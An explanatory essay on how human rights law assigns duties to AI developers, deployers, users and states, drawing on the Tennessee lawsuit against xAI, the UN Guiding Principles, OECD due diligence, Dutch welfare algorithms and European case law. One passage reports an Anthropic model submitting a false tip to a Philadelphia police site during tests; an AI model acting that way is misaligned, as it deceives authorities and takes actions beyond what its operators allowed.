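# Who Bears Human Rights Duties When Harm Flows Through an AI Model

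## Background: human rights law, business standards and the AI value chain

Human rights law sets out what people may claim from the states that govern them, and under international business standards, companies are expected to respect the same rights. When an AI model plays a part in a harm, it is often unclear which company, person or state should answer for it. One company may have built the model and another may have put it into a product. Someone then typed the request, and a state's laws either allowed these actions or failed to stop them.

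A lawsuit over events in Tennessee involves all four. In December 2025 someone anonymously warned a high school student that sexually explicit images of her were circulating online. According to her complaint, as summarised for the Associated Press by Loller (2026) in *Three Tennessee teenagers are suing Elon Musk’s xAI*, a person who knew her had used an image generator to make real photographs of her explicit, including one from a homecoming and one from a school yearbook. He allegedly did the same to at least 18 other girls and traded the results for explicit images of other minors. Police arrested him in late December. In March 2026 the student and two of the other girls sued xAI, Elon Musk’s AI company.

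According to Michigan Public's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the perpetrator used an unnamed app that ran on xAI's model and did not use Grok, xAI's own chatbot. They accuse xAI of licensing its technology to such app makers, often outside the United States, to "outsource the liability". xAI did not reply to reporters.

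The girls could ask four parties to answer for what happened. The perpetrator was the *user*, the person who operates or prompts a system. The app maker was the *deployer*, a company or public body that uses an AI system in its own activities or services. xAI was the *developer*, the party that builds or substantially adapts a model. The fourth party is the state, which wrote the criminal law that applied to the user and decides what a company must do before it releases an image generator. Criminal law reached the user within weeks, but it is much harder to determine what the app maker, xAI and the state owed the girls.

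### What a human right is in law

In law, a human right is a claim that every person holds as a person and that states have recognised. The basic list is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. The Declaration is a resolution rather than a treaty, so states later turned most of it into binding law through two 1966 treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as life, fair trial, privacy and free expression. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers rights to work, health, education and an adequate standard of living, which states promise to achieve progressively, as far as their resources allow. Lawyers call the Declaration and the two Covenants together the International Bill of Human Rights.

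The harm in the Tennessee case falls most naturally under Article 17 (privacy and reputation) and Article 24 (protection of children) of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United States ratified that Covenant in 1992 but has never ratified the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights.

Both Covenants place duties on states because a treaty binds the parties that join it, and the parties to these treaties are states. This is also practical, because governments run the police, courts and prisons, and only a government can pass laws that let people enforce the rights they have been promised. Lawyers usually divide a state's duties into three kinds. The state must *respect* rights, meaning its own officials must not violate them. It must *protect* rights by guarding people against abuse by others, including companies. It must *fulfil* rights by taking positive steps, such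 as building schools or funding legal aid.

A treaty reaches a company like xAI through the state's duty to protect. The Covenant obliges the United States to address the conduct of xAI and its customers, but it places no obligation on xAI itself.

### Ruggie and the Guiding Principles

By the 1990s many people thought this indirect route was failing. Ruggie (2008), in *Protect, Respect and Remedy*, blamed "governance gaps" between the reach of economic actors and the capacity of societies to manage the damage. A parent company is generally not liable for what its subsidiary does, even when it owns every share. A poor state may be unable to enforce its laws against a foreign firm, or may hold back for fear of losing the investment. The firm's home state may hesitate to regulate what happens abroad. The arrangement the Tennessee plaintiffs describe, in which a Californian developer licenses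 a model to app makers in other countries, would fit that account.

An expert body of the United Nations had already drafted the *Norms on Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises*, which would have placed on companies, directly under international law, the same range of duties that states had accepted by treaty. According to *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011), the draft set business against human rights groups and won little support from governments. The UN Commission on Human Rights declined to act on it and instead created the post of Special Representative on business and human rights in 2005. The Secretary-General appointed John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard.

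Ruggie disagreed with the Norms on two points, and his disagreement shaped what came later. One was the drafters' decision to limit the rights that companies had to consider. Ruggie's researchers coded 320 alleged cases of corporate abuse from 2005 to 2007 by the rights at stake, which ranged from protection from child labour to fair trial to participation in cultural life. He concluded that business can affect virtually any recognised right, so any short list would eventually omit one that mattered.

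Ruggie also objected to the scope of the duties. The Norms gave companies nearly all the duties that states have, and distinguished them only by calling state duties "primary" and corporate duties "secondary". Ruggie thought this would make it nearly impossible to tell who was responsible for what, and would encourage states and companies to blame each other. He argued that companies are specialised economic bodies that nobody elected. He wanted them to have a narrower responsibility, but one that covered every right.

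Ruggie (2010), in *Business and human rights*, also rejected the idea that a company's responsibility should grow with its capacity. He argued that a rich company in a small, poor country would then soon be doing the government's job without a democratic mandate, and the government would have less reason to build its own capacity. For Ruggie, the scope of responsibility depends on the harm that a company's activities and relationships do or could do. This applies fairly directly to AI. On this account, a developer with hundreds of millions of users does not owe people education or health care merely because it could supply them. It does have to consider every right its model might damage, and a general-purpose model might damage many.

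The UN Human Rights Council, which had replaced the Commission, unanimously welcomed Ruggie's framework in 2008 and asked for practical detail. By January 2011 Ruggie had held 47 international consultations, and ten companies had tested the draft due diligence provisions internally. On 16 June 2011 the Council endorsed the resulting 31 principles and commentary, the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), or UNGPs. The UNGPs rest on three pillars.

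- **The state duty to protect.** States must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by others, companies included. This is a standard of conduct. A state does not break international law merely because a company on its territory harmed somebody. It does so if the company's act counts legally as the state's own, or if the state failed to take those steps.
- **The corporate responsibility to respect.** Every company, whatever its size or sector, should avoid infringing human rights and should address the adverse impacts with which it is involved. An *adverse impact* is an action or omission that removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy a right.
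- **Access to remedy.** People whose rights a company has harmed should be able to get redress, in court or by some other route, since even good prevention will sometimes fail.

Ruggie chose the words "duty" and "responsibility" deliberately. He explained that he used "responsibility" to indicate that international human rights law does not generally impose the obligation to respect human rights on companies directly, although a country's own laws may require parts of it. The UNGPs are not a treaty and create no new legal obligations. Ruggie's choice of words postponed the dispute over whether companies already have, or ought to have, binding duties under human rights law.

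A "responsibility" in this sense is still demanding. It applies whether or not the local government meets its own obligations, and it goes beyond compliance with national law. A company also cannot offset harm with good works elsewhere, so a developer that gives its model free to schools has not made up for the harm done by images the model produced. Enforcement is weak, however, because a company that ignores the UNGPs risks its reputation but faces a lawsuit only where national law covers the same ground.

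How much a company must do about a harm depends on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it, or is only directly linked to it through a business relationship.

### The OECD Guidelines and the six steps of due diligence

A second set of standards comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states. Its *Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises*, which date from 1976, are recommendations from governments to companies on subjects including labour, the environment, bribery and consumer protection. In 2008 Ruggie complained that their human rights passages were vague and had fallen behind what many companies already promised voluntarily. The governments revised the Guidelines in 2011, adding a human rights chapter that follows the UNGPs, and updated the whole text again in 2023.

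The Guidelines are voluntary for companies, but each government that adheres to them must run a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints that a company has not observed the Guidelines. The office can offer mediation and publish a statement about the case, but it cannot order anyone to pay.

Both sets of standards ask companies to carry out *human rights due diligence*, a continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and reporting their adverse impacts. Guidance on how to do this for AI came late. In 2022 the Human Rights Council received OHCHR's *The practical application of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2022), a report by the UN human rights office on technology companies in general. The Council of Europe could later still write that nobody had produced general guidance on corporate human rights responsibility specific to AI, while noting that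 the OECD was at work on some. In January 2026 two OECD committees approved that text, the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. In it the OECD sets out six steps:

1. Embed responsible business conduct into policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential adverse impacts.
3. Cease, prevent and mitigate adverse impacts.
4. Track implementation and results.
5. Communicate how the company addresses impacts.
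6. Provide for remediation, or co-operate in it, when appropriate.

The UNGPs contain the same elements but arrange them slightly differently. They define due diligence as assessing impacts, acting on the findings, and tracking and communicating the response, and they treat the policy commitment and the remediation process as separate elements. The OECD puts everything into one sequence but expects companies to work on the steps simultaneously and repeatedly.

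A company that plans to add photo editing to an app, using a model licensed from someone else, would ordinarily assess risks to itself, such as lawsuits, bad press and lost customers. Human rights due diligence requires it to assess risks to other people, starting with those in the photographs, who never signed up for the app and may never hear of it. The company then has to judge how severe the harm could be. Under the UNGPs, severity depends on the scale of the harm, its scope (how many people it affects) and how far anyone can undo it. The harm from explicit images of a child is very hard to undo because copies persist, which is what the Tennessee plaintiffs fear.

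After finding the risk, the company would need to reduce it, for example by blocking certain edits or leaving the feature out. It would then check whether the blocks hold up when real users test them, publish information about the results, and have a way to help people whose pictures were edited despite the blocks. The UNGPs also recommend starting early, while the contract is still being negotiated. This is sensible for a licensed model because the contract may be the app maker's only chance to demand test results from the developer and the developer's best chance to forbid certain uses.

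The OECD presents its steps as largely compatible with existing AI risk frameworks, but says those frameworks give less coverage to engagement with affected people and to remediation. These two areas matter most to someone in the position of the Tennessee students.

### The AI value chain

A *value chain* is the set of organisations whose work goes into a product, from raw inputs to final use. The OECD sorts the companies in the AI value chain into three groups by what they do.

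| Group | What its members do | Who might belong to it in the Tennessee case |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of AI inputs | Provide data, data annotation, code, evaluation measures, capital, cloud computing or chips; run app stores | xAI's investors and chip suppliers; any store that listed the app |
| Companies that build and run AI systems | Design, build, adapt, test, release, operate or monitor a system | xAI; the app maker, if it adapted the model or operated the system for customers |
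| Users of AI systems | Use AI in their own operations, products or services, in any industry | The app maker, if it merely built a finished system into its product |

The OECD's "users" are businesses, such as a bank that screens loan applications with AI. The private individual who made the images belongs to none of the groups, because the OECD wrote its guidance for enterprises. A deployer in the sense used above can fall into either of the last two groups, depending on how much it does to the system before customers see it.

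The groups are meant to overlap. The OECD describes roles in the chain as non-linear and expects a company in several groups to fit its due diligence to all of them. If the plaintiffs are right about the licence, xAI belongs to all three. It builds a model, which puts it among the companies that build and run systems. It supplies that model to other firms as an input for their apps. It also owns the social network X, and a company that uses its own AI in a product of that kind is a user.

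Hoh, Nigam and colleagues (2025), in *Human Rights Across the Generative AI Value Chain*, a study for the consultancy BSR, describe a chain in which one actor's decisions affect the others. They conclude that an assessment has to cover the whole chain. That seems right, but it brings back Ruggie's worry about the Norms. The more parties share in a harm, the easier it is for each to say that another is responsible.

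*General-purpose models*, which can serve many tasks that their developers did not choose in advance, make this worse. A company that sells hammers has a fair idea of how people use them, but the developer of a general-purpose model may learn of a use only after it has hurt someone, through a complaint against a company two contracts away.

### Developer, deployer and the model's own behavior

The question of who bears human rights duties therefore has three parts. For the developer, the question is what a company is responsible for when someone it doesn't know uses its model to harm another person. The Tennessee plaintiffs allege that xAI knew its system could produce sexual images of children and released it anyway. Other developers will say, sometimes truthfully, that they could not have foreseen a particular use.

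For the deployer, the question is how much a company must find out about a model it did not build before offering it to customers. Deployers also include police forces, welfare offices and other public bodies. Human rights treaties apply in full to these bodies because their acts are the state's acts.

The remaining part concerns harm that no human wanted. In Tennessee, a person set out to make the images. By contrast, in October 2026 an Anthropic model submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the entry: "I may have information regarding this case." WPXI's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) counts the incident among several in which models acted in unintended ways during tests. The UNGPs cover a company's own acts and omissions and the acts of its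 business partners. A model is not a business partner, and in a case like this one nobody at the company chose the act.

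## What states owe when a public body or a company uses AI

The division of a state's duties into respect, protect and fulfil owes much to Asbjørn Eide, a Norwegian human rights lawyer who used it in a 1987 report to the UN on the right to food. Eide wanted to show that a single right can oblige a government to do several different things. A welfare office that scores benefit claims with an AI model illustrates these duties well.

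The obligation to *respect* applies when the state itself uses the AI. It allows justified interference, because most rights are not absolute. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among the member states of the Council of Europe, protects private life, but a government may interfere with it if the law provides for the interference, the aim is legitimate and the measure is proportionate to that aim. A model that reads claimants' tax records to look for fraud interferes with their privacy, but it violates their right to privacy only if the government cannot show that it meets these conditions.

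The obligation to *protect* applies when someone other than the state does the harm, such as a bank whose model rejects loan applicants from certain postcodes, or an app that makes fake nude images from people's photographs. The state breaches this obligation by failing to pass an adequate law or to enforce the one it has.

For the welfare office, the obligation to *fulfil* requires the state to provide staff who can hear appeals, legal aid for people who contest a score, and a way for people who cannot use a website to claim benefits. An office that replaces its caseworkers with a chatbot could breach this obligation even if the chatbot never made a mistake. The ban on discrimination applies immediately, even to the economic and social rights that governments may fulfil gradually.

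### Two Dutch welfare systems

From 2014 Dutch law allowed the social affairs ministry to run SyRI, short for the Dutch for "system risk indication". A city or a benefits agency asked for a project in a chosen area, and public bodies supplied records from up to 17 categories, including work, taxes, property, debts and education. A foundation working for the ministry replaced names with codes, joined the records and compared them with a risk model. Ministry analysts restored the names behind the matches and wrote a "risk report" on anyone who still looked suspicious, marking that person as worth investigating for benefit, tax or labour fraud. The law did not require anyone to tell the people concerned.

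Several civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8. The judges accepted that the state had good reason to use new technology against fraud. But the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that the model was simple, but the judges could not check this. They also could not check whether SyRI singled people out for being poor or having a migrant background, which was a real danger because the government had used it only in so-called problem districts. They declared that the provisions had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

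The court found an interference without counting the people SyRI had wrongly flagged, because the interference lay in pooling and profiling residents' data, whether or not they had done anything suspicious. The judgment comes from one first-instance court and binds nobody abroad, but its reasoning applies elsewhere, since a government that cannot or will not explain a system will struggle to show that the system is proportionate.

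The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved an allowance that parents receive in advance and that the Tax Administration can reclaim. From 2013 the Tax Administration ranked applications with a self-learning risk model, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International found in 2021 that these officials received no explanation of the score. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this and other uses of nationality were unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million.

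The repayment demands that followed ruined families. Officials read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's allowance over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, so bills ran to tens of thousands of euros. Early official estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the agency handling compensation has since recognised more than 40,000. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had placed more than 1,000 children from these families in care, though it did not establish how many of the placements resulted from the debts. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and blamed legislators and administrative judges as well as the Tax Administration. The cabinet resigned the following month.

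The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was only partly an algorithm scandal, though people often call it one. Some families came under suspicion through investigations of whole childminding agencies, without any risk score, and human officials and judges applied the all-or-nothing repayment rule. How much of the harm came from the algorithm matters little to the question of duty. The state chose the nationality indicator, the review procedure and the repayment rule, and because these were its own acts, its obligation to respect human rights covered them all.

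### When a vendor's conduct counts as the state's

Many governments buy their AI systems instead of building them, which raises the question of whether they are responsible for the vendor's mistakes. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) found significant gaps in the laws on how states buy and use AI. The report drew on submissions from more than 75 states, companies, civil society groups and academics.

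The usual starting point is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as ministries, courts and police. Article 5 extends this to people and bodies that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they are using that authority. Article 8 extends it to people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

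Suppose a company sells a welfare agency a model that assesses claims. Most commonly, an official receives the model's recommendation and signs the refusal. The refusal is then the act of a state organ under Article 4, so there is no need to rely on Articles 5 or 8. This is true even if the official signs everything unread or the software sends the letters automatically, because the agency still refuses the claim in its own name and under its own powers.

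If a statute gives the company these decisions, Article 5 would probably apply, since deciding who receives a public benefit is an exercise of governmental authority on most accounts. The Commission's examples include private security firms that a state hires as prison guards. The state would be responsible even if the company went beyond its instructions, because under Article 7 an empowered body that exceeds its authority still acts for the state.

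If the agency lets the company decide under a contract alone, with no law authorising it, it is uncertain whether the company's conduct can be attributed to the state. The Commission described Article 5 as a narrow category, limited to bodies that domestic law empowers. Article 8 would cover a company that followed an instruction to mark down foreign nationals. It might not cover engineers who added postcode to the model on their own initiative, even if the effect was the same. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels but was not responsible for all their abuses, because it lacked effective control of the operations. An agency that pays for a model and never examines how it works has much less control over it than the United States had over the contras.

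This gap gives the government limited protection. The engineers' choice may not count as the state's act, but the refusal letter does, and the claimant is complaining about the letter. Nor can a state absolve itself by delegating its obligations to private bodies, as the European Court of Human Rights held in *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* (1993), a case about a boy beaten at a private school. The vendor's conduct is separate from the state's only where it has nothing to do with the claim. If the company copied claimants' bank records and used them to market loans, it would be acting for itself, and the state would be responsible only for having failed to prevent it.

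### How much care a regulator owes

Under the doctrine of *positive obligations*, a state can breach a right by doing too little to prevent a wrong by a private party. The European Court of Human Rights has developed this doctrine furthest, and one of its leading cases involves an internet service.

In March 1999 someone placed an advertisement on a Finnish dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. It gave his age, described his appearance, linked to a page with his photograph, and said he was looking for an intimate relationship with a boy his age or older. The boy found out when a man emailed him offering to meet. The police asked the internet provider who had used the connection, but it refused because confidentiality law prohibited disclosure. The Finnish courts agreed that no law allowed them to order disclosure for this offence, and nobody ever identified the culprit.

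In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008) the European Court held that Finland had violated the boy's right to private life. Finland had made the conduct a crime, but the law did not protect him because nobody could enforce it. Finland argued in effect that the internet was new. The Court replied that in 1999 people already knew that criminals could use the internet anonymously, and that child sexual abuse had been a widely known problem for a decade. The boy might have sought damages from the service provider, but the Court held that this was not enough because he needed a way to pursue the person who had done it.

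Finland lost because it had no way to identify the offender. The standard is less strict when a state already provides some protection and the complaint is that it should provide more. *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, wounded him and killed his father. The Court held that police breach the right to life if they know or should know of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and fail to take reasonable steps within their powers. It found no breach in that case. In both cases it added that the obligation must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. Governments can therefore choose among reasonable measures, and harm alone does not prove that a state breached its duty.

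An AI developer rarely identifies a victim to the authorities in advance, so the *Osman* test will seldom help people harmed through a model. A more promising claim is the one the Finnish boy made in *K.U.*, that the state had no workable law against a known kind of harm. The events in Tennessee look mixed by this standard. The United States is not party to the European Convention, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, also expects states to exercise due diligence against private abuse. Police found and arrested the suspect quickly, so the failing in *K.U.* did not recur. Neither *K.U.* nor *Osman* settles whether due diligence also required safeguards at the developer before anyone could make the images.

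### The UN's 2026 report and Resolution 63/15

An OHCHR report on states and AI examines the due diligence that states owe under international law when a public body or a company uses AI. Companies have had due diligence standards since the UNGPs. The UN Human Rights Council requested the report in its July 2025 resolution *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, and OHCHR published it on 18 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

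According to García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, OHCHR treats due diligence for AI as an existing obligation. It traces the standard to old disputes between states and to environmental law, and relies most on a May 2025 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about the climate emergency. The court called for "enhanced" due diligence, meaning forward-looking risk assessment based on the best available science, with independent monitoring and access to remedy. OHCHR applies this standard to AI because AI systems are opaque, can spread a small error across a whole population, depend on intrusive data collection, and reach the public through supply chains that cross many borders.

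The duty arises when harm is foreseeable, whether or not a government foresaw it. Researchers have documented biased outputs and automation errors for years, so a government cannot claim that these harms were unforeseeable. The same reasoning applied in *K.U.*, where fewer dangers were known. OHCHR goes further and invokes the precautionary principle, under which a state may have to forgo a system if it cannot adequately assess or reduce the risks in an area such as policing or welfare. García Salamanca reads this as shifting the burden of proof, so that a state must show that deployment is safe and a claimant need not show that harm occurred. European case law on harm by private parties has not gone that far. The Hague judges came close in the SyRI case, but the state already bore the burden there because it was defending its own interference.

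OHCHR also singled out procurement. Many jurisdictions have a general requirement for public authorities to carry out impact assessments, but no binding standards for buying private systems to run public services. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, OHCHR recommended public registries of the AI systems that public bodies use, published impact assessments, and a right to contest AI-assisted decisions before a human reviewer. Regulators should be able to order independent audits of high-risk systems. Several of these measures address complaints that the SyRI claimants made, and a registry and a right of challenge would have helped Dutch parents who did not know that a model had scored them.

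García Salamanca mainly objects that OHCHR proposes no way to enforce any of this against a state that lacks the will or the technical capacity, and ends by inviting governments to use its advisory services. The report is also only an interpretation of the law, which governments may dispute. Its borrowing from climate law seems most open to challenge, because climate scientists agree broadly on what emissions do, whereas the effects of a given AI system depend on who uses it and for what. "The best available science" may therefore give a regulator far less guidance on AI.

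On 6 October 2026, the Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. Yuval Shany, a former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, describes it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law* as the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI's effects on human rights. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored it. Its preamble lists rights at risk, including privacy, non-discrimination, free expression, participation in public affairs and decent work. States reaffirmed that existing international law applies to AI from design to use. They called on each other to consider human rights when writing their own AI rules and to take appropriate measures against harm, with allowance for national contexts and capacities.

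Shany welcomes the resolution but judges that it "falls short in several ways". A year earlier, in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, Shany (2025) argued for a new international bill of human rights for AI. Resolution 63/15 is modest by comparison. Council resolutions do not bind states, and this one mostly restates duties that states already have, in terms loose enough for all 47 members of the Council to accept.

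ISHR's *HRC63* (2026) collects civil society groups' reactions to the Council's session. The groups welcomed the text's attention to economic and social rights and to the environment, but regretted that it does not deal sufficiently with AI-enabled surveillance or with freedom of assembly and association. They also wanted stronger language on how AI amplifies harm to historically marginalised groups. The limited treatment of surveillance is awkward for a document about state duties, since a state is most likely to violate rights itself through its police and security services.

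### The Framework Convention and private actors

The only treaty in the field is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe may join. Parties must ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system are consistent with human rights, and must provide for remedies and risk assessment. The Council of Europe has published a risk assessment method called HUDERIA.

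The Convention's obligations apply in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, so they cover the welfare agency's vendor. The drafters disagreed over whether other companies should come under the same rules, and they compromised. Each party files a declaration choosing either to apply the Convention's principles and obligations to other private actors or to take "other appropriate measures". The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights criticised this for leaving states to decide to what extent, "if at all", the Convention's measures apply to such companies. That criticism is a little too harsh, because a party that takes the second option must still address the risks that private actors create, in a way that fits the Convention's purpose. But it alone decides how, so an image app that sells to the public could face quite different rules in two states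 that have both joined.

The Convention also exempts national security activities and does not apply to national defence. It largely excludes research and development until a system is tested in ways that could affect people's rights.

The treaty enters into force about three months after five states, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. In early 2026, EDRM's *From Principles to Practice* (2026) reported that several states, including the United States, had signed but that the treaty was not yet in force. Signing alone does not bind a state to the treaty's obligations, but under the general law of treaties, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

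### A developer, a deployer and a victim in three states

Suppose a company in state A builds an image model and licenses it to an app maker in state B, and a man uses the app to make explicit images of a girl in state C. The Tennessee plaintiffs allege similar licences.

State C has the clearest duty. The girl lives there, so every human rights treaty C has joined protects her, and after *K.U.* a European state in C's position must at least be able to find and prosecute the man. C can also try to block the app, but it has little power over the developer unless its market is big enough for the developer to care about.

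State A could do the most for her, but its duty to do so is the most disputed. Under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state owes rights to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the girl has never been to A. Human rights bodies disagree about when jurisdiction extends to people abroad. The European Court generally looks for control over foreign territory or over a person. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), it refused to hear complaints by young Portuguese people against 32 other states over greenhouse gas emissions, although the harm was foreseeable. In a 2017 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court instead treated a state's control over the harmful activity as enough.

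Two UN committees have leaned towards the Inter-American view, but neither fully supports the girl's claim. The Human Rights Committee stated in 2018 that governments must act on corporate activities at home that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the right to life abroad, and her claim is mainly about privacy. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has a broader doctrine, but it covers a different treaty. Under the commentary to the UNGPs, which is more cautious, states are generally neither required nor forbidden to regulate what their companies do abroad. If A is the United States, her claim is weaker still, because the United States denies that the Covenant applies outside its territory and has ratified neither the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights nor the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

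She may still benefit from the duties A owes its own children. If A must require the developer to block sexual images of minors to protect girls at home, and the developer builds that block into the model, the block will also work in state C. This depends on A regulating the model itself, not just its sale at home. The Working Group complained that the EU's AI Act lets companies export systems that the Act bans inside the Union.

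State B is in the same position as State A, but has less power over the model and more over the app. B's position would change if its own security service ran the tool. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court held Britain answerable for intercepting the communications of two men who lived abroad, because the interception took place in Britain. Surveillance agencies therefore owe a duty to foreigners abroad in situations where a commercial app maker's home state might not.

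Data collection, processing and deployment take place in different countries, and no state oversees the whole. OHCHR calls this general problem "jurisdictional gaps". Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, addressed it on 7 September 2026 when he asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on what the technology should never do, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). There is less agreement on the form. Some contributors to the debate want a global treaty, while MAP-AI's *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, an open letter of October 2026 with 80 endorsers, favours many overlapping initiatives based on human rights law over one treaty and a single regulator.

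An older body of law might apply to state A without any of this. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which OHCHR cites among the roots of due diligence, sulphur dioxide from a private smelter in Canada had damaged farmland in the state of Washington. The arbitrators held in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury of that kind in another, and they held Canada responsible for the company's conduct. Nobody has established that the rule extends to images, and the arbitrators required clear and convincing evidence. The claim also belonged to the United States, not to the farmers, so the girl in state C would likewise need her own government to take up her case against the state where the developer is based.

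## Whether human rights law binds companies directly

The girl in state C may have claims against three governments, but human rights treaties give her none against the company that built the image model. Many human rights lawyers consider this a defect. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human rights protect people's basic interests, whoever threatens them.
2. Some companies hold power over people comparable to a state's.
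3. States often fail to protect people from companies.
4. Human rights law should therefore bind companies directly.

The UN came closest to accepting direct human rights duties for companies in August 2003, when a sub-commission of independent experts approved the Norms on Transnational Corporations. Under the Norms, companies would have had to promote, respect, protect and secure human rights within their "spheres of activity and influence". UN bodies would have monitored them, and companies would have owed reparation to the people they harmed. In 2004 the Commission on Human Rights replied that it had not asked for the text and that the text had no legal standing.

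John Ruggie wrote in 2006 that "doctrinal excesses" had engulfed the project. The drafters claimed to restate existing law, but he answered that a restatement could not bind companies because he found no generally accepted rule of international law that did so, apart from those on certain war crimes and crimes against humanity. His most persistent critic has been David Bilchitz, a South African legal scholar, in the article *The Ruggie Framework* (2010) and the book *Fundamental Rights and the Legal Obligations of Business* (2021).

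### Interests, power and failing states

People have the same interest in not being beaten whether the attacker is a policeman or a private guard. The objection to binding companies directly is that this shared interest does not settle who owes them what under human rights law. Most legal systems deal with the guard through criminal and tort law, and reserve human rights law for the state, which makes the laws and runs the prisons. The Convention against Torture follows this division by defining torture as pain that a public official inflicts, instigates or at least acquiesces in. A kidnapper who inflicts the same pain without any official involvement commits a serious crime, but not torture under the Convention.

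Bilchitz replies that states can have a duty to protect people from rights violations by companies and other private parties only if those parties already have a duty not to violate rights. He also cites the preamble to the Universal Declaration, which calls on "every individual and every organ of society" to promote respect for rights.

Bilchitz's argument from the state's duty to protect doesn't establish that companies have duties under international law, because a state can have a duty to protect people from something that has no duties itself. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for failing to protect a town from mudslides. Bilchitz could answer that states must also punish abusive companies, and that only wrongdoers deserve punishment. But a company can be a wrongdoer by breaking national criminal law, even if it has no duties under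 international law. So he has a good case that companies have a moral duty to respect rights, and a weaker one that international law already imposes a legal duty.

The claim about power is easier to attack. Even a very large company cannot conscript or imprison people, and its customers can usually leave. Ruggie also disliked the Norms' phrase "sphere of influence", because influence can mean either the harm a company does or the leverage it has. He did not think leverage over a problem made a company responsible for it.

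Bilchitz would weigh a company's capacity alongside the interest at stake, the victim's vulnerability, the company's impact on the victim, its social function and its freedom to pursue its own aims. Some of these factors fit AI well. A girl whose classmate uploads her photograph, for example, was never a customer, so she cannot protect herself by leaving. But this approach is less predictable than Ruggie's. A company's lawyer can more easily work with his question, whether the company is involved in a harm, than with a list of factors that a court will balance afterwards.

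The premises about interests and power are also in some tension. If it makes no difference who threatens a right, then a teenager with a phone should have human rights duties too, and corporate power is irrelevant. Power makes more sense as a reason to ask more of some parties than of others.

Ruggie agreed that states often fail to protect people, but his worry that states and companies would blame each other applies to any direct duty. A direct duty would also be hard to enforce, because enforcement needs a court and nearly all courts belong to states. A government that will not apply its own labour law to a foreign mining company is unlikely to apply an international treaty to that company.

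Bilchitz answers that a duty in international law would exist whatever the local government did, so judges in another country could apply it. South Africa offers some evidence that direct duties need not replace the state's. Its 1996 constitution can bind private parties, depending on the right and the duty involved. In *Juma Musjid* (2011), a private trust wanted a public school off its land. The Constitutional Court held that the trust had to respect the pupils' right to basic education. The government still had to provide the schooling. South Africa has strong courts, though, so its example is weak evidence about countries where protection fails most badly.

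Ruggie and Bilchitz agree that companies should not violate rights. They disagree about whether this is already a legal obligation, and about whether companies must sometimes do more. Bilchitz thinks a drug company with the only effective treatment for a disease may have to help people get it. The same reasoning could require a developer with the only reliable diagnostic model to help patients get access to it, though Ruggie's framework would not.

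### Twelve years of treaty negotiations

In June 2014 the Human Rights Council set up a working group to draft a binding treaty on transnational corporations and other businesses. Ecuador and South Africa led the proposal, which passed by 20 votes to 14 with 13 abstentions. The United States and the EU member states on the Council voted against it.

The working group adopted no treaty at its twelfth session, held in Geneva from 12 to 16 October 2026. Rusca (2026) reported in *¡Jaque mate! La larga marcha contra la impunidad de las transnacionales* that the states unanimously approved the Ecuadorian chair's plan for a new draft, three more thematic consultations and another round of negotiations in October 2027. Campaigners also asked for an international court that could try companies. Cuba and Palestine supported the idea, and the campaign said other delegations showed interest. Huruy (2026)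 wrote in *Un tribunal pour les multinationales* that the idea was gaining ground in Geneva, but governments have not agreed to create the court.

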